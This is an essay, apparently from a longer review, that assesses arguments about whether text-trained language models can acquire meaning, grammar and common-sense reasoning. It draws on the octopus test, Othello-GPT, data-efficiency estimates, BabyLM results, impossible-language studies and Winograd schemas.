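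Today's chatbots are also a less clean test of the argument than GPT-3, because their developers train them on human ratings of their answers and often on images. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from such additional data. However, their reason for expecting a text-only system to fail was weak. They rejected the reply that, with enough text, the octopus might keep giving good answers without understanding meaning. They argued that people always have new things to say, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs".

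That is true only if the octopus cannot combine what it has learned. A model that can apply a rule to new combinations, as code-davinci-002 did with SCAN commands, doesn't need a stored reply for every message. So the forecast depended on the older doubt about recombination as well as on the argument about meaning.

Bender and Koller described a result that might make them reconsider. Researchers had recently built programs that learned to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might show that accurate translation does not require understanding. One could likewise argue that giving good advice about the bear does not require understanding. This would preserve the claim that text-only models have no meaning,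 but would give up the prediction that they would fail at such tasks.

A "sufficiently sensitive test" can also never be finished, because whenever a model passes, the test may not have been sensitive enough, or the human may have read meaning into the reply, as A did with "Cool idea, great job!" *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) compares the octopus test with Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation, and finds that the octopus test has similarly severe drawbacks. Bender was still presenting the argument after ChatGPT appeared, in slides for a 2023 course at the University of Washington.

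### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the idea that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. Their main example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases, yet we can recognise each of them as a stamp, because a stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. So the meaning of "stamp" lies in how it connects with "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Philosophers call this view of meaning conceptual role theory.

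Similarly, people can use the physics equation F = ma (force equals mass times acceleration) correctly without being able to say what mass ultimately is.

A model could learn such connections from text. Piantadosi and Hill argue that people's concepts produced the text, so a learner can work back from the text to the concepts, just as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. Text records only a small part of how people use concepts, but mathematicians have shown that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a complicated system from a record of a single changing quantity. The octopus story relies heavily on intuition, which this result shows is a bad guide to how much a learner can recover from a record that seems to contain little. The result doesn't prove that text is enough.

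Some of their counterexamples are phrases with no referent, such as "perpetual motion machine". These don't refute Bender and Koller, who define meaning by communicative intents and allow those intents to be about abstract or purely hypothetical worlds. A more damaging point is that if meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to each other, settling whether a model has it requires looking inside the model, not just describing its training data.

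Relations between words also don't fully determine what the words refer to. A reader with only text could learn that left is the opposite of right and that most people write with their right hand, but these statements would be equally true in a mirror-image world, so the reader couldn't use them to work out which side is left. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, and treat it as one optional part of a word's role.

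### What a perfect learner could find out

Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no example inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They called the test "ridiculous" and said that this was the point, since anyone who knows what Java code means can run it. Colleagues pointed out that real code contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should produce and so tie the code to its results. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could use these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

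Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much such statements could reveal to an ideal learner. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in a context c:

$$A(e,e'\mid c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same value in } c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

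The learner must then represent each expression internally in a way that makes it possible to tell whether two expressions have the same value in any given context.

The learner can do this if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, querying whether each one equals the expression, and stores the position of the first match. "2+2", "3+1" and "4" all have the same first match, so they all get the same number. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list.

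If values can change with context, this may become impossible. Merrill and colleagues use programs that contain a number n and check whether it is smaller than a secret number M, which may be infinite. The learner has to find out whether the expression "n is less than M" always has the same value as "True". Suppose it asks about n = 1, 10 and 1,000, and the two match each time. M could be infinite, in which case they always match, or it could be 1,001, in which case they differ once n reaches 1,001. Asking about larger numbers leaves the same uncertainty, so no finite number of questions is enough.

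Merrill and colleagues see this as strengthening the octopus argument. The proof is sound, but it sets a very high standard, since the learner must be right in every context. A person limited to the same questions would fail too. If n has a known upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a language model to do badly on any practical test. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder than code, partly because words like "that" can depend on things outside the text.

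Their positive result is also limited. The learner can determine that "2+2" and "4" have the same value, but not what that value is. This is the mirror-image problem again, since the learner recovers relations between expressions but nothing that ties them to the world.

### Grounding at second hand

People who write text have seen bears and handled sticks, and their writing reflects this. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large amounts of text "somehow mirror the world" and that language models therefore already understand language in an elementary sense. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus argument is strongest if content can come only from causal or informational contact with the world. Some philosophers propose that content can also come from a match between a model's internal structure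 and the structure of the world.

Researchers can test for such a match, because if a text-trained model has the right relations between its words, a few examples should be enough to link a whole family of words to the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tried this with directions and colours on language models of several sizes, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. They drew small grid worlds in text, showed the model which arrangement counted as "left", and then tested it on related words such as "right". For colours, they paired names with codes giving the amounts of red, green and blue. The smaller models did poorly, but the largest could use the words in the examples and several that the examples had left out.

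The model might have remembered colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. This changed what each word stood for but kept the relations between the words. GPT-3 did far better on the rotated worlds than on worlds where they had assigned the words at random, which suggests that it was using the relations. Piantadosi and Hill cite the experiment as a sign that the models had the right relations before anyone gave them examples. A strict critic can reply that grids and colour codes in a prompt are still text. But the result counts against the idea that more text brings a model no closer to the world, since the largest model needed only a few examples to link words to the grids and colour codes.

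Othello-GPT is a simpler case, because everything in its training data happens on a board of 64 squares. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time.

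Li and colleagues then trained a second small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the vectors inside Othello-GPT. At best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with roughly 26% for an untrained version of Othello-GPT. They also altered the vectors to correspond to a different board, and Othello-GPT then mostly predicted moves that were legal on that board. So Othello-GPT was using the information about the board that the probe had found.

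A simpler probe, which could only compute weighted sums, got about 20% of squares wrong. This suggested that Othello-GPT stored the board in a complicated way. Neel Nanda later found that the simple probe works well if it sorts the pieces into those of the player about to move and those of the opponent, instead of into black and white.

Like Othello-GPT, which was trained only on lists of moves, the octopus had only a record of messages about a world it couldn't see. Learning to predict moves evidently can lead a network to infer the hidden state of the game. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves determines the board position completely, whereas no conversation determines everything about an island. The result also doesn't refute the strict claim about meaning, because nothing in the network connects a move to a physical board.

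*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) brings the comparison to real images. It reports that simple linear transformations can map word vectors from language models onto vectors from separately trained vision models, accurately enough to find the right visual concept from the text alone. The usual way to find such a transformation is to take some words with text vectors $t_i$ and matching image vectors $v_i$, and choose the matrix W that minimises

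$$\sum_i \lVert W t_i - v_i \rVert^2 .$$

Researchers then apply W to words they did not use to choose it. If the nearest image vector is the right one, the two models must have arranged their concepts in similar ways, which is strong evidence that text carries information about how things look. But when researchers choose W from matched pairs, those pairs provide the link between words and pictures that the octopus lacked.

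### Pictures and robots

Bender and Koller called adding photographs or records of interaction "an exciting avenue of research", so success with pictures cannot refute them. It can show how much a model had already learned from text. In 2022 DeepMind built Flamingo, which could answer questions about pictures, by training new layers to connect a vision network to a language model already trained on text. The new layers learned from pictures paired with text, but the language model's weights stayed unchanged, so it did not have to relearn words.

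Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, rejects a strict barrier between machine and human understanding, but argues that text leaves out too much and that still images don't supply all of it. One example is whether someone can pull a particular block out of a tower without making the tower fall. Moore also thought that scaling would become too expensive. Projecting from the results of PaLM, a large Google model, he estimated that perfect scores on a range of English tests would take about 4 trillion parameters and a billion dollars, which seemed infeasible. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 already has a parameter count of that order.

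In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) writes that nobody can honestly claim not to be surprised by what ChatGPT can do. He keeps his main point from 1990, however, and maintains that the model still lacks a direct connection between words and things through the senses and action. He suggests that language itself, in very large amounts, contains regularities that partly make up for this. The symbol grounding problem had never implied a specific level of test performance, but it had evidently led him to expect less.

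In a later exchange with ChatGPT, *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, Harnad disagrees with a colleague who proposed putting a chatbot into a robot and letting it connect its words to what it saw and touched. He argues that a robot must learn how to act toward a kind of thing before it can attach a name to it, for example by learning to eat edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones. He estimates that about 1,000 words learned this way would be enough to define all the others. He says language models are "as useless as a bible to a baby" before that point but could be good tutors after it.

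Engineers can test this prediction by checking whether a robot with a language model learns its first categories faster than a robot without one. Flamingo is some evidence against it, because its language model was trained first and connected to images afterwards. Harnad could answer that describing a mushroom in a photograph is not the same as knowing what to do with one. He also says he aims to explain how people can do what they do, which is a different project from building useful tools.

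## Grammar from raw text: a 2019 estimate of the data needed

Linguists who doubted that neural networks could learn grammar usually relied on the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children who grow up with the same language arrive at much the same one. In 1965 Noam Chomsky concluded that children must be born with constraints, called Universal Grammar, on the grammars they consider.

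English questions are the usual example. A child could explain how "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" with either of two rules: move the first "is" to the front, or move the main clause's "is". The first rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children don't seem to make this mistake, even though, according to the argument, they rarely hear the longer questions that would show the first rule is wrong.

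A network trained only on text has no Universal Grammar. If the argument is right, the network should either learn the wrong rules or need far more words than a child hears.

### Why weak assumptions cost data

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, gave a statistical reason to expect a large need for data. Suppose a learner trains on a data set D and then predicts f(x; D) for an input x, when the best possible prediction is g(x). Its squared error, averaged over all the training sets it might have received, has two parts:

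$$E_D\big[(f(x;D)-g(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(E_D[f(x;D)]-g(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{E_D\big[(f(x;D)-E_D[f(x;D)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is how far off the learner is on average, and comes from wrong assumptions. Variance is how much its prediction depends on which examples it happened to get.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A rigid learner that always predicts 8 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A flexible learner that predicts 6 after half of the possible training sets and 14 after the other half is right on average but has a variance of 16. If its variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the flexible learner needs four times as much data to match the rigid learner's expected squared error of 4. With 16 times as much, its error falls to 1.

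Geman and colleagues regarded neural networks as flexible learners of this kind. For hard problems such as recognising speech, they expected the necessary training sets to be "prohibitively large", and they noted that faster hardware would not change this. They concluded that learning complex tasks was "essentially impossible" unless designers built the right biases into the machine. But they accepted that a flexible learner with enough data can get as close to the right answer as anyone likes. Their pessimism therefore depended on how much data people could collect, and they didn't say how large a training set would be prohibitive.

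### What 125 networks learned about agreement

van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, did give a number. They asked whether larger networks and larger collections of text would cure the grammatical errors of language models, with a footnote pointing to *The Bitter Lesson*.

They trained 125 LSTMs, a type of recurrent network then common in language modelling. Each had two layers of 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 units and was trained on 2, 10, 20, 40 or 80 million words of Wikipedia. They trained five networks for each combination of layer size and amount of text, each on a different portion of the text.

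The test used pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar, such as "the author laughs" and "the author laugh". A network passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The harder pairs put other nouns between the subject and the verb. In "the author next to the guards has books", a network that just matches the verb to the nearest noun will give "have" a higher probability than "has".

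When the verb was next to its subject, every network trained on at least 10 million words averaged over 99% accuracy. With "the movies the security guard has are good", where "has" must agree with "guard", accuracy levelled off at around 70%. On sentences like "the manager that the architects like doubted himself", accuracy stayed between 61% and 76% regardless of the size of the network or its training data.

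The networks also did badly on "the authors laugh and have books", which has no distracting noun. They did better on "the authors know many different languages and have books", although "have" is further from its subject there. A network that had learned that both verbs agree with "authors" should do at least as well on the shorter sentence.

Layers of more than 400 units brought no further improvement. Accuracy rose when the data grew from 2 to 10 million words and again from 20 to 40 million, but there was no clear gain from 10 to 20 million or from 40 to 80 million.

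### The extrapolation

To estimate how much text would be enough, van Schijndel and colleagues assumed that each doubling of the data removes the same share r of the remaining errors. If the error rate is e₀ after n₀ words, then after n words it is

$$e(n)=e_0\,(1-r)^{\log_2(n/n_0)}.$$

This is a power law, like the scaling laws of 2020.

If a network is 80% accurate after 40 million words and each doubling of the data removes 15% of its errors, its error rate falls from 20% to 17%, then to about 14.5%. To be 95% accurate, it must reach an error rate of 5%, a quarter of the starting value. Since 0.85 to the power of 8.5 is about a quarter, this takes about 8.5 doublings, or some 15 billion words. The estimate depends heavily on the share of errors each doubling removes. At 30%, 600 million words would be enough, while at 10% it would take about 370 billion.

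For the real estimates, they took r from the step between 20 and 40 million words, which brought the largest improvement of any step after the first. The table gives some of the results.

| Sentence (correct/incorrect verb or pronoun) | Tokens for human-like accuracy | Tokens for 99.99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| the author next to the guards has/have books | already reached | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| the movie that the guards like has/have drama | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁹ |
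| the manager that the architects like doubted himself/themselves | 6 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| the movies the security guard has/have are good | 8 × 10¹³ | 10⁴⁶ |
| the authors laugh and have/has books | 9 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁹⁶ |

In summary, they said that every construction still below human level would need over 10 billion tokens, and that most would need trillions for perfect accuracy, which they called "impractically large". For most constructions, the estimate for perfect accuracy was in fact far beyond trillions. They concluded that learning grammar from a realistic amount of text would probably require building grammatical structure into the network or teaching it explicitly. This remedy matches the theory that networks lack the necessary inductive bias, although the estimate itself came from a measured trend.

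### Corpus, curve or architecture

The belief that such a corpus was impractical was the first to prove wrong. GPT-3, published the next year, was trained on 300 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which two of the 2019 paper's three authors co-wrote. That is more than the 2019 estimate of the data needed for human-like accuracy on six of the eight constructions where models had fallen short.

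Current chatbots practically never write "the authors laugh and has books". The size of the corpus can't fully explain this, because nobody will ever collect 10³² words. For that construction, either the curve was wrong or it didn't apply to later networks.

The estimate depended heavily on which step in training data was used to project the curve. For "the movie the guards like has drama", the step from 20 to 40 million words gave an estimate of 4 × 10¹⁰ tokens, but the step from 40 to 80 million gave 2 × 10¹⁶ and the one from 10 to 20 million gave 10³⁸. Van Schijndel and colleagues chose the step with the largest improvement, which favored scaling. But a rate measured over one doubling is weak support for a forecast about dozens more.

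The estimates were also for LSTMs, and the field soon moved to transformers. The 2019 team had checked two, GPT and BERT, trained on 1 billion and 3.3 billion words. In seven of ten tests of subject-verb agreement, they did no better than the LSTMs. This was a good reason at the time to doubt that transformers would help, but the comparison was rough. BERT learns to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides, and the team gave it only the words before the verb. Another researcher gave it both sides and got much better results.

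The best evidence on architecture comes from later transformers trained on about as much text as the largest LSTMs. Their developers mostly report scores on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar, on which individual people score nearly 90%. Wilcox and colleagues report that a transformer trained on 100 million words scored 85%, while Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and a much larger training set, scored 84%. BLiMP differs from the 2019 test, but it also covers agreement, and this result makes it unlikely that learning ordinary grammar requires billions of words.

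The transformer, ELC-BERT, had made more than 450 passes over its 100 million words, or some 45 billion words in total. However, when Wilcox and colleagues limited it to 20 passes, its overall score dropped only slightly. All three parts of the 2019 argument therefore had problems: the corpus turned out to be practical, the curve was unreliable, and a somewhat different network needed much less text.

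### How good the grammar became

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of this research, finds that the best transformer is at or above human level in 7 of 11 BLiMP categories, and that larger models trained on more data generally do better. The top model with complete results is RoBERTa-large, from 2019. On a similar test in Quebec French, *QFrBLiMP* (2025) reports that accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, matched or beat people on 14 of 20 phenomena, but on one it scored 49% while people scored 84%.

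An average score hides failures of this kind. Kulmizev and Nivre warn in *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) that a single score treats syntax as one skill when it is many. Sentence pairs are also an indirect test, since people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative.

In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) asked chatbots directly whether sentences were grammatical. They chose hard sentences, such as (in shortened form) "The shirt that the seamstress who the officer had investigated needed cleaning", which lacks a verb for what the seamstress did. ChatGPT-4 got 80% right and people got 76%. But the model was ahead only on the grammatical sentences, where it scored 93.5%. Its overall score implies that it caught only about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues thought it "possible but unlikely" that scaling alone would fix this.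 They collected ChatGPT-4's answers in September 2023, so the results are weak evidence about today's models. But the results do show that a model can write grammatical English and still be poor at spotting other people's errors.

### Learning from as much text as a child hears

The doubt about data efficiency has held up much better. Wilcox and colleagues estimate that children hear about 3 to 7 million words a year. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, at least 150,000 times what a child hears by age 12.

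Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The table shows BLiMP scores for an ordinary transformer and two winning designs. The scores come from Wilcox and colleagues and from a review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
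|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, an ordinary transformer | 63% | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 81% | 86% |

The winning designs, trained on 10 million words, outperform the ordinary transformer trained on 100 million. One of the changes behind ELC-BERT keeps a word's position separate from its content, much as Smolensky proposed separating roles from words. Wilcox and colleagues think this may make abstract roles such as "subject" easier to learn, but they can't tell how much it contributed, because ELC-BERT includes several changes. Another team got 86% with an ordinary kind of network by cutting the 100 million words into chunks and recombining them 40 times. Training on the same phrase in many contexts probably helps a network treat it as a unit, which fits the finding that varied training data improves recombination.

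Imitating the way children encounter language has helped less. Giving models simple sentences before complicated ones brought only marginal gains in 2023. Bazin and colleagues also find no consistent benefit from training on transcripts of adults talking to children rather than on Wikipedia.

The third challenge, held in 2025, limited models to about ten passes over their data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models again matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, but all fell short of it on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks. In the 100-million-word track, the winner on language tasks averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 of the best version of GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit. The paper also reports that models trained on so little data don't learn reliably from examples in their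 prompts. Basic grammar seems to need much less text than the abilities that made GPT-3 notable. The 2026 challenge adds Dutch and Chinese.

### Whether this refutes the poverty of the stimulus

If a network without Universal Grammar learned English from about as many words as a child hears, it would show that such learning is possible, though not that children learn that way. Wilcox and colleagues think the first BabyLM results are relevant to this question. They looked at the parts of BLiMP that test constructions from the poverty of the stimulus debate, including questions, and found that models did about as well on these as on the rest.

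Bazin and colleagues disagree that the results refute the argument. They point to PoSH-Bench, a newer test aimed at those constructions, on which a GPT-2 network trained on 10 million words scored 65%. An ordinary transformer trained on the same number of words scores 63% on BLiMP, so the newer test may not be much harder for it. The 81% score on BLiMP came from GPT-BERT, a better design. Their stronger evidence is that GPT-2 networks barely beat chance on questions like the one with the barking dog, whether trained on 10 million words or 50 million.

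Another test measures inductive bias directly. Researchers train a model on sentences sorted in a way that fits both a superficial rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and a grammatical one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". They then check which rule it learned, on a scale from −1 for always superficial to 1 for always grammatical. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 after training on 100 million words, above Llama 2's 0.26. But Bazin and colleagues note that most entries to the 2023 challenge tended to learn superficial rules. They conclude that current models neither refute the poverty of the stimulus nor prove that Universal Grammar is necessary, which seems right on this evidence.

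### Languages no human could learn

Chomsky, who repeated the point after ChatGPT appeared, also objects that a language model can learn languages that no child could. Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks the constraints that all human languages seem to share, for example by using word count instead of sentence structure to decide where a word goes. If a network learns such a language as easily as English, its success with English is weak evidence about how children learn.

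In 2020 Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers retrained a recurrent network on three altered versions of English with unnatural structures, and it learned agreement in all of them. But in 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues reported that a small GPT-2 learned real English more easily than impossible variants. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues in response that the variants that proved hard were more complex or random, so any learner would struggle with them.

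*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also found that a network learned natural language better. A small GPT-2 reached a loss of 0.83 on it, compared with 1.63 on a version with an unnatural rule for negation and 1.81 on reversed text. Reversing word order destroys no information, so an ideal learner would predict reversed text equally well, provided the tokens were the same. Greater complexity therefore can't easily explain that gap. But the experiment trained only one network per language, and *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites work in which models did not distinguish normal from reversed English.

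Studies of several languages at once weaken the case for a human-like bias in language models. *Anything Goes* (2025) finds that, across languages, models do not separate real ones from impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that each language scores much like its impossible variant, and that the variant often scores better. On balance, these models probably have some bias toward natural word order, but nothing like the constraints that Chomsky attributes to children.

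This is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of how children learn, and weaker constraints may help explain why the model needs so much more text than a child does. But it wasn't a reason to expect the model to fail to learn English. A learner that can pick up impossible languages as well as real ones is more flexible than a child, and Geman and colleagues themselves held that enough data can make up for flexibility.

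## Common sense: Winograd schemas and lists of trick questions

Grammar often doesn't determine what a pronoun refers to, so readers work it out from what they know about the world. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines on sentences with such pronouns. He wanted an alternative to Turing's test, in which jokes and evasive answers can conceal a program's lack of understanding.

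### A trophy and a suitcase

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, set out the rules. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words, where the change makes a pronoun refer to something else:

- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big."
- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small."

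In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second "it" is the suitcase. People see this at once because they know a thing won't fit inside something smaller. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included a pair of sentences about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence.

The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the nearest noun, or uses any other trick that ignores the changed word, has exactly a 50% chance of being right.

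Levesque and colleagues also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", the words "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so they recommended replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They called a good schema "Google-proof". They argued that words like "given" and "received" appear in similar contexts, so a large collection of English text "would likely not help much" in telling when the answer changes, unless somebody had already posted the answers on the Web.

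They expected success to come from programs with explicit knowledge about space, time, emotions and so on, but added that if statistics worked better, "so be it". They made the usual four-step argument but added expected scores: a program without common sense should score near 50%, and people should score close to 100%.

### From 58% to 90%

Six programs entered the only contest, which took place in 2016. The first round had 60 pronoun questions, taken mostly from published texts, and the best program got 58% right. If each question had two possible answers, random guessing would score at least that high about one time in eight. Most of the other entrants gave their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples. According to the organisers' page for *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize and the second round never took place.

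Language models soon did much better. One common method replaces the pronoun, at position k in the sentence, with each candidate c, and adds up the log probabilities of the words that follow:

$$S(c)=\sum_{t>k}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},c,w_{k+1},\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The program picks the candidate with the higher score. For the trophy sentence, it compares the probability of "is too big" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". This is still a statistic learned from text, but it uses the whole sentence. Levesque and colleagues had checked some of their schemas by counting Google results, which is a far cruder measure.

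The table shows how scores rose on the standard set of 273 sentences and on WinoGrande, a harder successor. Most of the figures come from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), and the GPT-4 figure comes from *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025).

| System | Year | Winograd schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program that searches for knowledge | 2018 | 57.1% | |
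| Recurrent language models | 2018 | 63.7% | |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% | |
| BERT, trained further on pronoun questions | 2019 | 72.5% | |
| RoBERTa, trained further on WinoGrande | 2019 | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| T5, trained further on WinoGrande and other common-sense questions | 2021 | | 91.3% |
| GPT-4, with a few examples in the prompt | 2023 | | 87.5% |
| People | | 92% (on 143 sentences) | 94% |

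GPT-3's score is the most relevant to scaling, because it had no special training on pronouns.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that models were exploiting flaws in the questions. They paid crowd workers to write new pairs of questions and other workers to check them, which left 53,000 valid questions. They then used a language model to turn most of these into vectors, and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of the vectors. Questions that the classifiers got right at least three quarters of the time were candidates for removal. After repeated rounds of this, 12,282 questions remained.

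WinoGrande removed pairs of questions that a program could answer from word associations. In one, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can solve this by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loved. The best model scored 15 points below people on the questions that remained, but two years later the gap was about 3 points.

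Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's creators and Gary Marcus, conceded that the test had been beaten. They wrote that it had been "a mistake to assume" that working out pronouns requires common-sense knowledge. In terms of the four steps, they gave up the premise that the capability needs the property. They still saw little evidence that language models could reason consistently with common-sense knowledge.

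Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, predicted in a February 2011 email to Davis that people would solve the challenge by brute force without solving the problem of understanding. So this is not an excuse made after the fact, though it may look like one.

The known flaws in the questions don't fully explain the scores, though. Other researchers found that word associations gave away the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences. A program that got all of those right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. Tests of explanation give better support for the sceptical reading, because models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right reason for it. Kocijan and colleagues also found that more than half of WinoGrande's filtered questions had lost their twin, and with it the guarantee against simple tricks.

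### Questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong

Critics also wrote short lists of questions that any adult could answer. Marcus's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020) gave GPT-2 the beginnings of sentences to complete. Asked for the total when somebody puts two trophies on a table and adds another, GPT-2 answered "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?'" It also put the total for four plates with one cookie on each at 24 cookies, and wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English.

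GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark. Marcus described the model as a huge experiment in John Locke's idea that minds can learn nearly everything from experience, and concluded that "so far it has failed". He took the failures as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches.

GPT-3 appeared a few months later. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-3 handled Marcus's questions well. The prompt presented them as part of a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who "answers your questions clearly and correctly". A pure language model continues whatever text it gets, so a prompt in which sensible answers are the likely continuation can make a large difference.

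Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then wrote harder questions for GPT-3 and discussed them in the *MIT Technology Review* article *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway. GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half and removing the top half.

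Marcus and Davis published the full results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), counting 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They had designed the questions to be hard and dropped any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 answered sensibly. They therefore called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked people not to use the questions as a benchmark.

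In June 2022 Hofstadter described in *The Economist* how he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. It gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", though he later changed his mind about such systems.

A LessWrong user replied that GPT-3 could often spot nonsense questions if the prompt told it to answer them with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and ran an experiment to check. The prompt does show that GPT-3 could tell more questions apart than its first answers suggested. Current chatbots usually point out that nobody can walk across the English Channel.

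On a podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the bolder claim that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He said that no text explains this. In 2019 he had taken the other side, dismissing Marcus's counting examples as a quirk of numbers.

This was an in-principle claim with a clear test, so a single text-trained model could refute it. ChatGPT, released that November, could answer the question. LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn a fact only if a text states it. People write about waiters carrying glasses on trays and about cups sliding when a ship tilts, and learning the pattern behind such passages helps a model predict them. The podcast made the example famous, so current models may have seen it in training, but they also answer versions with other objects, such as a phone lying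 on a book.

### Alexander, Marcus and the next model

The blogger Scott Alexander saw a cycle in which a critic lists trivial tasks that a model fails and says they need true intelligence, a bigger model does them, and the critic finds new ones. In *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022), he gave nine of Marcus's old GPT-2 questions to a newer version of GPT-3. Depending on how strict the grading was, it got between five and seven right, including the ones about trophies and cookies.

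He also tried six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer version 4.5 out of 6. Its answer to the dining table question was now to take the legs off. It still failed on a story about buying Jack a top, which it continued with "He will like a bottom."

Alexander concluded that such failures were poor evidence of a permanent limit, because they kept disappearing in the next model. He didn't claim to have shown that the models were intelligent, and noted that someone could keep patching ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and critics would still be right that it understood nothing.

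In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he and Davis had used their questions only as samples of a general weakness. OpenAI hadn't given them access in 2020, so they relied on about 150 tests that someone else ran for them, and they never expected models to keep failing every example. Marcus cared more about whether the same kinds of error kept appearing in physical, social and practical reasoning, and he thought they did.

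On his account, larger models had been trained on more word sequences but still had no model of the world, so there had been "zero qualitative change". Tripping up a better model might take three paragraphs instead of one. Davis had just gotten GPT-3 to fail on his first try, even with a popular new prompt, "Let's think step by step". He asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 answered nine months from now, because a new cow takes nine months to be born.

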